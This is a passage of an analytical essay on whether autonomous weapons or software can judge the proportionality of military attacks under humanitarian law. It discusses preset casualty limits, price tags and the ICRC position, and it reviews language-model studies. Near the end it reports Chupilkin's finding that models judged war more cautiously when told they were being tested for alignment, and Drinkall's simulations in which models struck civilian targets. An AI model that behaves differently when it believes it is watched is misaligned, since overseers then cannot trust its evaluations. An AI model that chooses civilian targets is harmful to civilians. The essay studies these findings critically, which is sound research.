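Suppose another headquarters squares the ranks. A's advantage is still 1 and B's becomes 4. The order hasn't changed, and there is no new information about either target. But both ratios are now 1, so any value of p permits both attacks or forbids both. If the headquarters cubes the ranks instead, B's advantage becomes 8 and its ratio falls to 0.5. A limit of 0.75 would then permit B, with its four deaths, and forbid A.

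A ranking contains only an order. Dividing by the ranks assumes that rank 2 means twice as much advantage as rank 1, which no one has established. Doubling every score would be harmless, because the state could halve p to compensate. But squaring the scores would change the ratios between them, and the formula depends on those ratios.

Zurek and colleagues suggest using real numbers for the scores, but this doesn't establish what the scores measure. An annotator who gives one result a 2 and another an 8 may only mean that the second is a lot better. If so, who lives or dies could depend on how annotators happened to spread their answers over the scale.

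Arkin's table does not have this problem because the software never divides anything. The designers could relabel the five levels 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 without changing any row's limit. However, someone has to decide separately for each row what is excessive.

The ratio can work if the military advantage of each target is set to the largest number of civilian deaths officers would accept in order to destroy it. If they would accept three deaths for the truck, its advantage is three, and an attack is lawful when the expected deaths are no higher than that, so p is 1. The formula would then be exactly as good as the officers' judgment, but they would have done all of the weighing before the program started, and the division would add nothing. Preset values for types of target can still be useful as a way for people to judge in advance, but not as a formula for judging.

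### Counting advantage in lives

The ratio needs a unit of advantage that doesn't already assume the answer. Elliot Winter, who teaches law at Newcastle, proposes one in *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law* (2018). He measures harm in lives lost and injuries inflicted, and advantage in lives saved and injuries prevented. The advantage of destroying a tank would be the friendly lives and property it would otherwise have destroyed.

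Winter's model is the calculus of Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century English philosopher who held that an act is right if it produces more pleasure than pain. Bentham measured pleasures and pains by features such as their intensity, duration, certainty and the number of people affected. Winter wants officials, lawyers, ethicists and officers to work together to put values on the equivalent features of an attack before a weapon is deployed, away from the danger and confusion of battle. The weapon would only do the calculation. States could publish their values, and might agree to give civilian harm extra weight.

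Counting lives does solve the scale problem. Ten lives saved is twice as many as five, so a headquarters that squared the figures would be misstating them. Counting lives also gives the limit p a plain meaning, as the number of civilian deaths a state will accept for each life it saves. Many governments would be very reluctant to publish that number, which may be a point in the proposal's favour.

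But it is hard to count the lives that an attack saves. The shells on the ammunition truck might land on a full barracks or an empty field, so even this fairly simple case requires a guess about a battle that the strike is meant to prevent. Other advantages can hardly be measured in lives at all. An army that destroys a bridge's defences to cross the river may lose more soldiers by crossing than by staying where it is. Its officers could reply that the crossing will shorten the war, and count everyone who would have died in the extra weeks as saved by the attack. With a generous enough guess, they could justify almost any strike. The treaty requires a "concrete and direct" advantage in order to exclude such reasoning.

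Winter prefers to count the military advantage of the whole operation, not only that of the single attack, which leaves more room for speculation than necessary. Several states read the rule similarly. He insists that they must then count harm just as broadly, including long-term damage to civilians' physical and mental health. That is fairer than counting only the advantage broadly, but it requires two speculative totals instead of one.

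A common unit also doesn't settle every comparison. Winter asks how one death compares with the prevention of a dozen serious injuries, and leaves the answer to the people who set the values. He points out that governments already put a price on life, as the US Department of Transportation did in 2016 when it valued a statistical life at $9.6 million. That figure helps officials decide how much to spend on safety, but not how many civilians they may kill to save a soldier.

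Winter notes that Bentham did not expect anyone to apply the calculus with mathematical precision to every judgment, but thinks that computers have changed this. Computers have made the arithmetic faster, though arithmetic was probably never the main difficulty in applying the calculus.

### Weighing without numerals

Perhaps explicit numbers are a mistake, and a program could weigh harm against advantage roughly, as people do. The best account of how this might work comes from constitutional law, where courts ask whether a statute restricts a right too much for the good it does. Giovanni Sartor, in *The Logic of Proportionality* (2013), argues that judges reason about quantities even when they use no numbers. Drawing on psychology, he observes that people, like animals, can judge approximate magnitudes, so we can see that one crowd is bigger than another without counting. Załuski, in *Remarks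 on Giovanni Sartor's Paper, The Logic of Proportionality*, describes this reasoning as quantitative but non-numerical.

Sartor, quoting the Israeli judge Aharon Barak, says judges should compare the extra security a law brings with the extra harm it does to a right, rather than comparing security and liberty as such. Similarly, a commander has to decide whether three deaths are excessive for destroying a particular truckload of shells, not what human life is worth compared with victory.

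This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks that weighing is impossible without a unit, but it is less help to a programmer. Sartor's model reaches an overall verdict by multiplying the effect on each value by that value's weight and adding up the results. He says that this requires quantities that can be added and subtracted, whether or not anyone writes them down. Squaring those quantities would change the verdicts, as it did with the ratio. Judges who don't use numerals still rely on a particular scale, though they may not notice which one.

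One part of his theory needs only an ordering of harms and an ordering of advantages. If a court has found one measure disproportionate, it must also reject another that does more harm for no more benefit. Suppose military lawyers agree that three civilian deaths are excessive for the truck on a quiet front. Then four deaths are excessive too, and so are three deaths for an empty truck. If they agree that three deaths are acceptable on the eve of the offensive, then two are acceptable as well. A program could apply this reasoning, and squaring the ranks would not change its results because their order would stay the same.

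The method leaves many cases undecided. If attack B has a greater advantage than attack A but also kills more people, a ruling that A is lawful doesn't settle whether B is. Sartor resolves some of these cases by comparing proportions. In his example, a court has ruled that storing DNA samples for ten years harms privacy more than it helps security. The court must also reject a twenty-year limit if it would add greatly to the harm and only a little to the benefit. This takes more than a ranking, because someone has to say how much the harm and the benefit have each grown.

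*A Quantitative Approach to Proportionality* (Sartor, 2018) restates the model and keeps the requirement of consistency with precedents. For weapons, this requirement is the most promising part of the approach because it assumes little. A weapon could attack only when a past ruling clearly covered the case and hold fire otherwise. It would still go wrong if the new case differed in a way that the program had no variable for, as with the gun crew that changed sides overnight. Courts have also judged few individual attacks, so an army would probably have to collect opinions from its own lawyers and officers, and those would help only if they mostly agreed.

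### From weapons to advice and test scores

Some later work has more modest aims. *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022), by Tomasz Zurek, Taylor Woodcock, Magdalena Pacholska and Tom van Engers, describes a model for decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons. The model also weighs expected harm against expected advantage. It derives the overall value of military advantage from narrower values, such as ground gained and disruption of the enemy's activities. A commander who thinks the program has overrated the ground gained can therefore say so and disregard the result.

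Breaking military advantage into parts doesn't settle how much each part should count. According to the Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023), Woodcock has since concluded that such tools currently lack the capacity for the contextual and value-based judgments that proportionality requires, although she helped to build such a model.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is paying for tests instead. Its *ASIMOV* programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) aims to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. The programme does not develop autonomous systems or algorithms for them. DARPA (2024) announced in December 2024 that it had awarded seven contracts. The programme has two phases and lasts 24 months, according to Keller's *COVAR to explore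 ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, so it would end around the close of 2026. DARPA's programme page gives the programme's aims but no results.

Arkin has used DARPA funding to work on a scoring system of this kind. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which he wrote with the roboticist Alan Wagner and others, proposes giving a weapon a number, called an "autonomous readiness level", for each of the Pentagon's five principles for responsible AI. On the principle of responsibility, for example, 0 means that the proposed use is illegal, and 1 means that it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers stand for percentage improvements over that minimum. Letters mark conduct beyond what the law requires, such as an A for deliberately reducing civilian harm further.

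The scores would depend on the difficulty of the scenario, the design of the weapon and its behaviour in many simulated versions of a mission. The example is again a convoy between a hospital, an apartment block and a taxi. Running many versions improves on the 2009 demonstration, because a weapon that spares the hospital in one version may hit it in another where the convoy stops a little further west. But the paper labels its network of claims and evidence "under development" and gives no score for any actual weapon.

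A simulator can count how often a weapon hits the hospital, but it can count how often the deaths were excessive only if someone has already decided which were. Here, the lawyer who defines the minimum makes that decision. It is also unclear what a percentage improvement in legality would mean, since we can measure a 20 per cent reduction in deaths but not a 20 per cent reduction in excessiveness.

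### Whether these systems test the treaty's rule

Even a perfect implementation would be useless if it followed the wrong rule. *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018) describes the treaty's rule as prohibiting attacks expected to cause excessive incidental harm.

The ratio proposed by Kwik and colleagues comes closest, because it uses the right two quantities, harm and advantage, and sets a separate limit, p, for excess. However, if p is fixed, twice the advantage always justifies twice the harm, a rule that isn't in the treaty. A commander might accept one death for a minor target and still refuse a hundred deaths for a target a hundred times as valuable.

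Arkin's table avoids this, since its designers can choose any limit for each row. But it grades targets by importance, while the treaty's rule concerns the advantage of attacking a particular target at a particular time. The governor's estimate of carnage also includes casualties among soldiers, which the treaty's rule doesn't count.

Winter quotes the treaty's wording but applies a different test, which is whether the harm exceeds the gain. Suppose an attack would save ten soldiers and kill eleven civilians. Winter's calculation forbids it if all lives count equally. Under the treaty, a reasonable commander might find that eleven deaths are not excessive. A state may adopt the stricter test, but it should know that it is choosing to do so. Winter regards proportionality as simply a utilitarian principle, but Bentham would also have counted the suffering of enemy soldiers. Sartor's test also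 looks at the net balance of harm and gain, as one would expect in a theory about legislation.

The readiness paper's definition is the furthest from the treaty's. Arkin and colleagues describe proportionality as using no more force than necessary to achieve the military objective. Suppose the least force that will destroy the ammunition truck is one small missile, which will also bring down the apartment block and kill thirty people. That attack would meet this definition. Dropping a needlessly large bomb on the same truck in an empty desert would fail, even with no civilians nearby. The 2009 governor at least compared the harm with the importance of the target. Unless the scoring system does the same, a weapon could score well on proportionality while breaking the treaty rule.

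## The case that commanders can judge in advance and leave machines to apply the result

People chose every entry in Arkin's table before the simulated drone could use it. Some writers conclude that software doesn't need to weigh anything. They argue that a commander can decide before launch how much civilian harm an attack may cause, and the weapon can stay within that limit. On this view, nobody has to turn the judgment into an algorithm, because the weapon only applies the result.

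A casualty limit is easy to program but hard to set in advance, because the weapon strikes later, perhaps at something the commander has never seen. The commander's judgment has to hold for circumstances that don't yet exist.

### A limit set before launch

Schmitt had already suggested, in his reply to Human Rights Watch, that a person could fix the maximum harm for a type of target. He developed the idea in *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) with Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lieutenant colonel who taught in the same department. They think it would generally be reasonable, in intense fighting, to value an enemy tank at one civilian. The weapon could then attack a tank only if its estimate of civilian deaths was no higher than one.

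The number is low because military advantage depends so much on circumstances. A strike that destroys a command post and kills five civilians brings more advantage early in a war than when the enemy is in disarray and close to defeat. A tank far behind the lines is a less valuable target than one firing on friendly troops. A weapon that can't tell these situations apart needs a limit that would be acceptable in nearly all of them.

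The simplest version has a fixed limit, and the commander doesn't use the weapon if the fighting has become so light that destroying a tank no longer justifies any civilian death. A more flexible weapon would let operators set the limit before each launch or change it by radio while the weapon is searching.

Schmitt and Thurnher say that people would still make the subjective judgments the law calls for, only earlier. Programmers make some when they set the limits on a weapon, and the commander makes the decisive one by sending it, with those limits, into a particular place. A commander who sends a weapon into a city where its imprecision makes excessive harm reasonably likely has broken the law, whatever the software does next. The programmed limit is more like an order about when to hold fire than a legal verdict, so an army can make it stricter than the law requires.

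The commander therefore has to foresee what the weapon will encounter, which gets harder the further ahead they must look. Schmitt and Thurnher say the decision to use the weapon generally becomes less reasonable the longer it operates after its last human input. For instance, planners may have studied when people in a neighbourhood leave for work, but those habits can change. Schmitt and Thurnher don't give a time limit.

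### Dividing the work between people and software

In *AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality*, Zając (2023), a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, gives a fuller defence of judging in advance. His subject is ethics, but he starts from the legal wording, which involves three tasks: forecasting the harm, assessing the advantage and deciding whether the harm is excessive. He argues that different people can do these tasks at different times, and that software can do the forecasting.

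Commanders already rely on specialists and programs for the forecast. Zając points out that if people had to calculate the blast themselves to judge proportionality, few of the lawyers and philosophers who argue about hypothetical strikes could judge them. He keeps the other two tasks for people because he thinks no AI without human-level understanding could judge excessiveness. But people can sometimes do both tasks hours or even days before a strike.

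Soldiers in combat rarely make the whole proportionality assessment themselves. A tank gunner usually doesn't know how destroying one enemy tank will affect the campaign, and trusts that somebody at headquarters has thought about it. An autonomous weapon that follows headquarters' judgment is in a similar position, at least as long as nothing unexpected happens.

Zając describes the forecast as physics rather than ethics. He is right that it isn't ethics, but only part of it is physics. A blast model can predict whether a wall will fall, but the number of people behind the wall changes from hour to hour. A weapon overhead may not be able to detect them, so it has to use information loaded before launch, which goes out of date just as the commander's judgment does. Zając would have military staffs give the weapon a database of power plants, hospitals and similar sites, so that it doesn't kill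 people indirectly by cutting off their electricity or medical care. This should work fairly well for buildings because they don't move.

A limit of three deaths doesn't specify how the software should treat a small chance of many more. The commander has to decide that too, perhaps by setting a maximum acceptable chance of a much worse result.

### Zając's three methods

The most cautious method is to use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, or to program them to refuse any attack that would do more than negligible harm. Felling a tree in a dense forest would count as negligible. The weapons would then never have to weigh harm against military advantage. Wagner thought such a restriction would make them ineffective for most operations. Zając disagrees, because it would still allow almost all air combat and most naval combat, which he says interest military planners most,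 as well as some fighting in deserts, jungles and fortified zones. An aircraft could fly autonomously in these settings and return to human control for attacks near a town.

A commander can also judge a particular target beforehand, for example by choosing a railway bridge and deciding how many deaths would be too many. When the weapon arrives, it estimates the harm and attacks only if the estimate is within that limit. Zając sees no moral difference between this and sending a pilot with the same instructions, and armed forces already use casualty thresholds for strikes that people carry out. The machine's estimate might even be less biased, since a pilot who wants the mission to succeed may be tempted to understate the harm. How long the judgment stays valid depends on the target. A rail link will probably matter just as much tomorrow, whereas a house at the centre of the enemy's defences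 may have no military value an hour later.

The method that critics dispute most is what Zając calls a "price tag". In a long war between regular armies, commanders would decide every few days how many civilian deaths they would accept to destroy a tank in a given sector. A weapon would then search the sector for tanks and apply the number to each one it found. Zając argues that destroying a tank nearly always brings some advantage because it leaves the enemy with one fewer. Destroying a particular tank may be worth much more because of where it stands, but the weapon can't detect that extra value and counts it as zero. It would therefore not carry out some attacks that an officer with more information could lawfully order.

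In a 2020 book, the legal scholar Amoroso objects that price tags trivialise the judgment by reducing it to a quantity. Amoroso also cites Louise Doswald-Beck's remark that nobody can say a factory is worth a certain number of civilians. Zając replies that nobody has to find the exact number. He believes reasonable people would agree that a hundred civilian deaths are too many for destroying a tank in the overwhelming majority of cases, and that one death is not too many in most cases. If people couldn't agree even on this, he says, commanders and judges could not apply the rule.

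That argument is a good defence of a limit of one, but it doesn't support a limit of ten. Reasonable officers might disagree about most of the numbers between one and a hundred, and Zając himself says that plausible answers to such questions can differ by a factor of ten or more. To be safe, an army would have to choose a number near the bottom of that range, as Schmitt and Thurnher did.

### The ammunition truck, after launch

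Suppose that on the eve of the enemy offensive a commander sets a limit of three expected civilian deaths for each attack on an ammunition truck in one sector. At eight in the evening, a weapon takes off to search the supply roads for twelve hours. If it finds the truck beside the apartment block at half past eight, forecasts three deaths and attacks, the result is the same as if the commander had ordered the strike then. Little has changed since launch, and a reasonable commander could accept three deaths that night.

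Now suppose that the front moves at midnight. The enemy guns withdraw forty kilometres, and the truck is stuck behind a collapsed bridge with shells that nobody can fire for a week. Three deaths are now hard to justify, but the weapon's limit is still three. Operators who can reach the weapon need only change the limit to zero. They can't do that if jamming has cut the link, and poor communications are one of the main reasons for using an autonomous weapon. The error is less serious if the front moves the other way and makes the truck more valuable, because the weapon then only fails to make an attack that would be lawful.

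Or suppose a ceasefire begins at six in the morning, two hours before the weapon is due to stop. Destroying the truck would bring hardly any advantage if the ceasefire holds, and might well end it. Zając discusses a similar case, in which a commander learns that the enemy is about to surrender but can't contact the weapon. He compares the weapon to a soldier who hasn't heard the news.

If the news was a surprise, the comparison seems a fair guide to blame, but it is less convincing as a prediction of what will happen. A soldier without a radio may notice that the guns have gone quiet and that the drivers are smoking beside the road, while the weapon only checks whether the truck matches its target profile. A long-range cruise missile is a closer comparison because it can also stay in the air for a long time, but somebody has chosen its target. And if the newspapers had been reporting ceasefire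 talks all week, the commander should have set the weapon to stop earlier or not launched it.

It is also hard to give a truck a fixed military value in advance because, unlike a working tank, which is worth something wherever it goes, a truck gets most of its value from its cargo. Zając asks what a supply truck is worth but doesn't give a figure. If the weapon's sensors can't detect the cargo, cautious software would have to treat the truck as empty when looking up the military advantage and as full when forecasting the explosion. It would then never attack a truck beside the apartment block.

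Judging a particular target works much better here. A commander who knows what a truck is carrying and where it is going can accept three deaths from attacking it tonight and let the permission expire after an hour.

### Every possible strike

The ICRC reaches a stricter conclusion from the same gap between launch and strike. In its position paper, revised in December 2025, it stresses that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. When activating the weapon, the user must therefore ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful, whatever triggers them, across the whole area and for the whole time the weapon is active. This includes allowing for every relevant change the user could reasonably foresee. The ICRC believes that users can do this only under strict limits.

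A little arithmetic shows why the limits matter. Let L be the largest number of civilian deaths that a reasonable commander would accept for one particular strike, and let T be the price tag that the weapon applies to all of them. Then every possible strike is safe only if

T ≤ the smallest L among the possible strikes

Suppose four trucks might use the road tonight. Three are carrying shells, and each would justify three deaths, so L is 3 for each. The fourth is empty, so its L is 0. T can't be set at the average, 2.25, because each attack has to be lawful on its own, and restraint in three attacks can't excuse unjustified deaths in the fourth. If the commander knows about the fourth truck and the weapon can't recognise it, T has to be 0. Searching a larger area, or searching for longer, adds possible strikes, which can lower the smallest L but never raise it. Tight limits on area and time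 therefore reduce the number of mistakes and can also make a higher T lawful.

This worst-case rule would be too strict if it covered facts that nobody could have discovered, since the law accepts reasonable mistakes. If one truck in ten runs empty and no feasible check would show which, the anticipated advantage of attacking a truck is somewhat less than that of attacking a full one, but it isn't zero. Zając treats abandoned tanks this way. He expects weapons to mistake some of them for working tanks and wants commanders to account for how often this will happen.

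Cases are harder when a person could have found out what the weapon could not. The ICRC says that using an autonomous weapon doesn't excuse a failure to take precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. If a crew watching a video feed would have seen soldiers unloading the truck, the commander may have been obliged to send the crew. Schmitt and Thurnher accept much the same principle. They think the law forbids using an autonomous weapon when an available alternative would do the same job with less civilian harm and without significant risk to its operators.

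The ICRC also says that advance instructions are not enough by themselves, because the duty to call off an excessive attack continues after launch. It wants users to be able to watch the weapon and switch it off in time. If that isn't feasible, the weapon should destroy or disable itself. In the ceasefire case, a timer set for six o'clock would have solved the problem only if someone had known at launch when the ceasefire would begin.

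A further objection to price tags is that an army fights a war of attrition by destroying a great many tanks and trucks, and the loss of any one of them may make very little difference. The ICRC allows a user to consider several strikes together when they serve a single objective, such as destroying the radars of one air-defence system. Otherwise, the concrete and direct advantage of each strike must justify that strike on its own. Zając can answer that the Red Cross *Commentary* itself counts weakening the enemy's forces as a military advantage. Losing a tank weakens them, and one civilian death may not be excessive in relation to that advantage. The ICRC's objection is harder to answer for a single truck on a quiet front.

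### How far the two sides agree

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The treaty would also limit how long these weapons operate, how far they range and how many attacks they make, and would keep them away from civilians and civilian objects.

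A weapon that hunts warships under supervision for a few hours in an empty stretch of sea would satisfy both the ICRC and Zając. They may also largely agree about strikes on a particular target. Under the ICRC's definition, a weapon isn't autonomous just because it steers itself or locks on to a target that someone has already defined. So a missile that flies to a bridge chosen by a commander and turns away if it detects too many people might not count as an autonomous weapon.

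A weapon that searches for tanks in a sector where some civilians remain could be acceptable to Zając but would fall outside the ICRC's limits. The ICRC would also rule out some trucks as targets before anyone considered proportionality. For example, it says a weapon meant to strike ordinary trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily attack civilians fleeing in similar ones.

Governments divide along similar lines. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compared states' submissions to the international talks on autonomous weapons and the views of 27 legal experts at a November 2022 workshop. It found broad agreement that problems are least likely when the targets are military by nature or no civilians are present. It also found that states accept some, but not unlimited, reliance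 on autonomous functions.

Some states held that a person's judgment must come reasonably close in time to the attack to remain valid. The United States and the United Kingdom held that people could judge much further ahead if the technology and the circumstances allowed. Bruun and colleagues say that supporters of this position still need to explain how far ahead is acceptable.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an attack, since each new attack requires a new legal assessment. The United States has said that activating a weapon might not be an attack, and that a single firing might be only part of one. Some experts at the workshop said that every shot is an attack. The ICRC now holds that a separate attack occurs each time the weapon selects and strikes a target, but that all these attacks begin when someone activates the weapon. If a weapon strikes ten trucks in a night, the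 American reading could make it easier to cover them with one assessment. The ICRC's reading requires the user to assess all ten strikes before launch, without knowing which trucks the weapon will hit.

### Why cities divide them

In a city, soldiers and civilians often live and move in the same streets, and damage to a water main or a power line can harm people far from the explosion. The ICRC would therefore keep autonomous weapons out of cities unless civilians were absent. Zając's most cautious setting, which allows no expected civilian harm, would have roughly the same effect, but it would still let a weapon fly over a city and attack wherever its software forecast no harm. If the software failed to detect a family in a cellar, the attack would kill them. The ICRC's limit would protect the family by keeping the weapon out of the city.

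A blanket limit can also prevent a less harmful attack. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside and a busy office building next door. He assumes up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the command centre. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms and guns would kill the soldiers, plus three to five civilians whose mops or telephone receivers it mistook for weapons. Wood concludes that the law would require using the drone, since it would do the same job and kill fewer civilians. The ICRC's proposed treaty would forbid the drone, both because it targets people and because civilians are present, but would leave the bomb available.

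One objection is that a drone that picks out a cleaner and shoots her has attacked a civilian, while the bomb kills her incidentally. Wood answers that the commander attacked the command centre in both cases, and that everything after launch only carries out a process, like the flight of an artillery shell. Even if he is right, the example depends on knowing the drone's error rate. He can stipulate three to five deaths, but a real commander would need tests in buildings with cleaners and telephones.

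The example does show that advance judgment can be possible in a city. The command centre is fixed, the commander knows what it is, and the drone works inside one building for a short time. A commander could therefore think through most of what might happen, which nobody could do for a drone that searched the city all night for trucks. The ICRC's requirement that every possible strike be lawful can distinguish between these two missions, but its proposed limit on civilian presence can't.

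The ICRC has a practical reason to prefer the blunter limit. States disagree about what the existing law requires, and a specific treaty rule would be clearer. The ICRC cites landmines as a precedent. States first tried to restrict their use near civilians, but most later decided this was not enough and banned anti-personnel mines altogether. It would also be easier for an investigator to check whether civilians were living in the area than whether a commander had really considered every possible strike. But the rule would sometimes forbid the weapon that would have killed fewer people. How often that would happen depends on how well real drones perform, and Wood's figures are hypothetical.

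## The case that software can learn the judgment from people

Arkin's table and a commander's preset limit both require someone to write down, before launch, how many deaths are too many. Software that learns from examples needs neither these numbers nor a definition of "excessive", much as a child can learn what "rude" means without being given a definition. Its developers collect many human judgments, or just a large amount of human writing, and adjust a model until its answers resemble the ones people give.

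Researchers trained a model called Delphi on 1.75 million human judgments about everyday morality. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Delphi handled small changes of context better than earlier models, and many people found its answers to dilemmas intuitive. Large language models need even less preparation, because they learn mostly from text that people wrote for other purposes.

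Some lawyers think large language models could be useful in their field. *Large Language Models and International Law* (Deeks and Hollis, 2025) lists assessing the legality of specific acts among five ways the models could change international legal work. Armed forces already have suitable tools. According to the University of Amsterdam's *LegAId*, a research project on military legal chatbots, the American military requires its officers to use a system called GenAI.mil, and the Dutch have their own "DefGPT". Commanders might one day ask such a system whether a planned operation is legal. An officer can ignore that advice, but an autonomous weapon would act on the model's answer directly.

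### What learning gets around

Software that learns from people avoids the critics' best argument, because nobody has to write common sense down as instructions. A language model has learned from many descriptions of funerals, so if a report mentions that a coffin was carried into an apartment block beside an ammunition truck, the model can infer that mourners will follow.

Unforeseen facts are also less of a problem for a language model. A hand-written program had no variable for gun crews that changed sides overnight, but a language model can take in that news as an ordinary sentence. The news still has to reach the model, so this doesn't help a weapon whose radio is jammed. If the model gives a verdict directly, nobody has to give military advantage a number and divide by it.

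Learning the judgment from people leaves other objections unanswered and makes one worse, because a trained model is harder to inspect than a table. A lawyer can read row 5 of Arkin's table and object to it. A trained model also has a point at which its answer changes from "strike" to "hold fire", but that point depends on billions of numbers that no lawyer can interpret. Testers have to look for it by asking about three deaths, then four, then five, and hope that the answers don't depend on the wording. The judgment also still belongs to particular people, in this case those whose examples the model learned from. If those examples mention only deaths, the model can't learn from them how commanders weigh a wrecked power line.

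### What models have learned about reasonableness

Civil courts often ask what a reasonable person would have done, a standard as vague as that of the reasonable commander. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) tested whether language models have picked up how ordinary people apply it. Asking the models directly would prove little, because a model may have memorised legal textbooks or may give the answer the questioner seems to want. So Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, treated each new session with a model as a separate experimental subject. Sessions keep no memory of one another, so a model given one version of a story couldn't adjust its answer to fit another.

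Arbel repeated three published studies of lay judgment, using models to simulate about 10,000 decisions. In the first, on negligence, the models' judgments, like people's, depended more on whether others take the same precaution than on weighing its cost against its benefit, which is the test textbooks teach. In the second, the models matched people in treating a lie about the essential nature of a transaction as undermining consent more than a lie about something that merely matters to the decision. In the third, on contracts, the models followed people in rating hidden fees as more enforceable than fair.

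This is good evidence of learning, because a model that only repeated the textbook would have got the negligence study wrong. But Arbel also found that the models were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at judging how much each one matters. They overstated some effects and understated others. That is a problem for proportionality, because officers already know that civilian deaths and military advantage both matter and have difficulty deciding how much weight to give each.

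In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 500 people 25 questions that each called for an amount, such as how long a police traffic stop should take or how much notice a landlord should give. About half gave the "reasonable" amount, and the rest gave the ideal one. The researchers also asked 26 models for the reasonable amount, 20 times per question. They conclude that the models' answers broadly tracked people's. The two sets of answers differed detectably on 23 of the 25 questions, but most of the differences were moderate.

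Some were not. These are the median answers to five of the questions:

| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |

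In each case the models were more favourable to the government or to companies. Patel and colleagues treat this pattern as suggestive because they hadn't designed the questions to look for it. A lean towards the government would matter in targeting, because the government is the one that wants to attack. The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of men, white people, older people and graduates than to those of other groups.

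The models also tended to give more uniform answers than people did. When asked about a landlord's notice, nearly all of them answered 24 hours. Several American states set a figure for this by law, and American immigration law sets a removal period of 90 days, so the models may have repeated a rule when the question called for a judgment. The law sets no such figure for proportionality, but newspapers have printed casualty thresholds, and a model might use one of those.

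Some lawyers would welcome uniformity. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* argues that AI is likely to make some of the vaguer parts of targeting law more objective. If every weapon gave the same answer about the same truck, commanders and civilians could at least predict it. But getting "24 hours" from 26 models shows only that the models agree, and if a shared answer about civilian deaths were wrong, every weapon would repeat the mistake.

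Neither study involved soldiers or war. Patel and colleagues told their models not to explain their reasoning and gave them no facts about particular cases, whereas a proportionality judgment depends almost entirely on the facts of the case.

### When one word changes the verdict

Changing one word in the description of a target, such as "full truck" to "empty truck", can change whether three deaths are excessive. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a test of whether models respond to such changes as people do. On 30 familiar moral scenarios, the models' ratings matched people's. The researchers then changed a few words in ways that changed the meaning. People rated campaigning for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning for the release of wrongfully convicted ones, but the models rated the two about equally.

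The researchers conclude that models generalise from similar wording more than from similar meaning. This may not be true of all language models, but such a failure would matter for proportionality judgments. It also means that a model's agreement with people on well-known cases is weak evidence that it has learned their judgment, because it may have seen those cases, or close variants of them, in its training text.

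More capable models may not be closer to people either. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), models from every major provider moved further from a baseline of American adults as they became larger and more capable. The paper describes this result as preliminary because it rests on few questions and one human sample. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) found that models object more strongly than the public does to harming some people to help others. A weapon with that leaning might not carry out strikes that the law allows. But it isn't safe to assume that learned judgment would err on the side of caution, because a weapon that leaned towards the government might carry out strikes that the law forbids.

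### Two experiments about war

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to play a national leader deciding whether to launch a full-scale war. Each scenario forecast the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost as either "low" or "high", which makes 32 combinations. The models rated their willingness to start the war from 0 to 100, ten times for each combination. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with an extra opening sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values, which brought the total to 12,800 ratings.

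With the extra sentence, average willingness fell from about 21 to 7, and scores fell for all 20 models. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models, and civilian victims had the largest effect for the other three. With it, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12, mostly because the models responded less to success and domestic support. Across all the models, Chupilkin found no clear increase in the relative weight of civilian harm.

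The experiment concerns the decision to start a war, which a different body of law governs, so its scores don't measure whether a particular strike would be proportionate. But they do complicate testing for proportionality, because if one sentence can change which facts most affect the answer, a model could weigh civilian deaths one way in a legal review and another way in the field. Domestic support also influenced the answers. A war's popularity at home isn't a concrete and direct military advantage, so a model that gave it weight when judging a strike would be applying the wrong test.

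*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) came closer to the conduct of war by having models choose actions over many turns of a simulated crisis. Drinkall ran 90 simulations in three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and measured how often the models chose civilian targets and "dual-use" ones, which serve both civilians and the military. All three models attacked civilian objects. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The average casualty value Drinkall assigned to the models' actions rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

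These figures mainly concern the choice of targets. Deliberately attacking a civilian object is illegal however great the advantage, so a model that does so breaks the law whether or not the attack is proportionate. The casualty values are more relevant, but they measure only harm. A rise to 27.7 might reflect growing indifference to civilians or more valuable targets, and only the first would be a failure of proportionality. Drinkall's models are also old by now. The large differences between them are probably the more lasting result, since an army that chooses a model also chooses how readily it accepts civilian deaths.

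### A closer test

Language models handle many clear prohibitions well. Most of the eight models that Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) tested in *From Rogue to Safe AI* refused requests that plainly violated IHL. Futurism's *Strike One* reports that GenAI.mil described an order to kill two survivors clinging to a wrecked boat as unambiguously illegal. Neither case required weighing civilian harm against military advantage.

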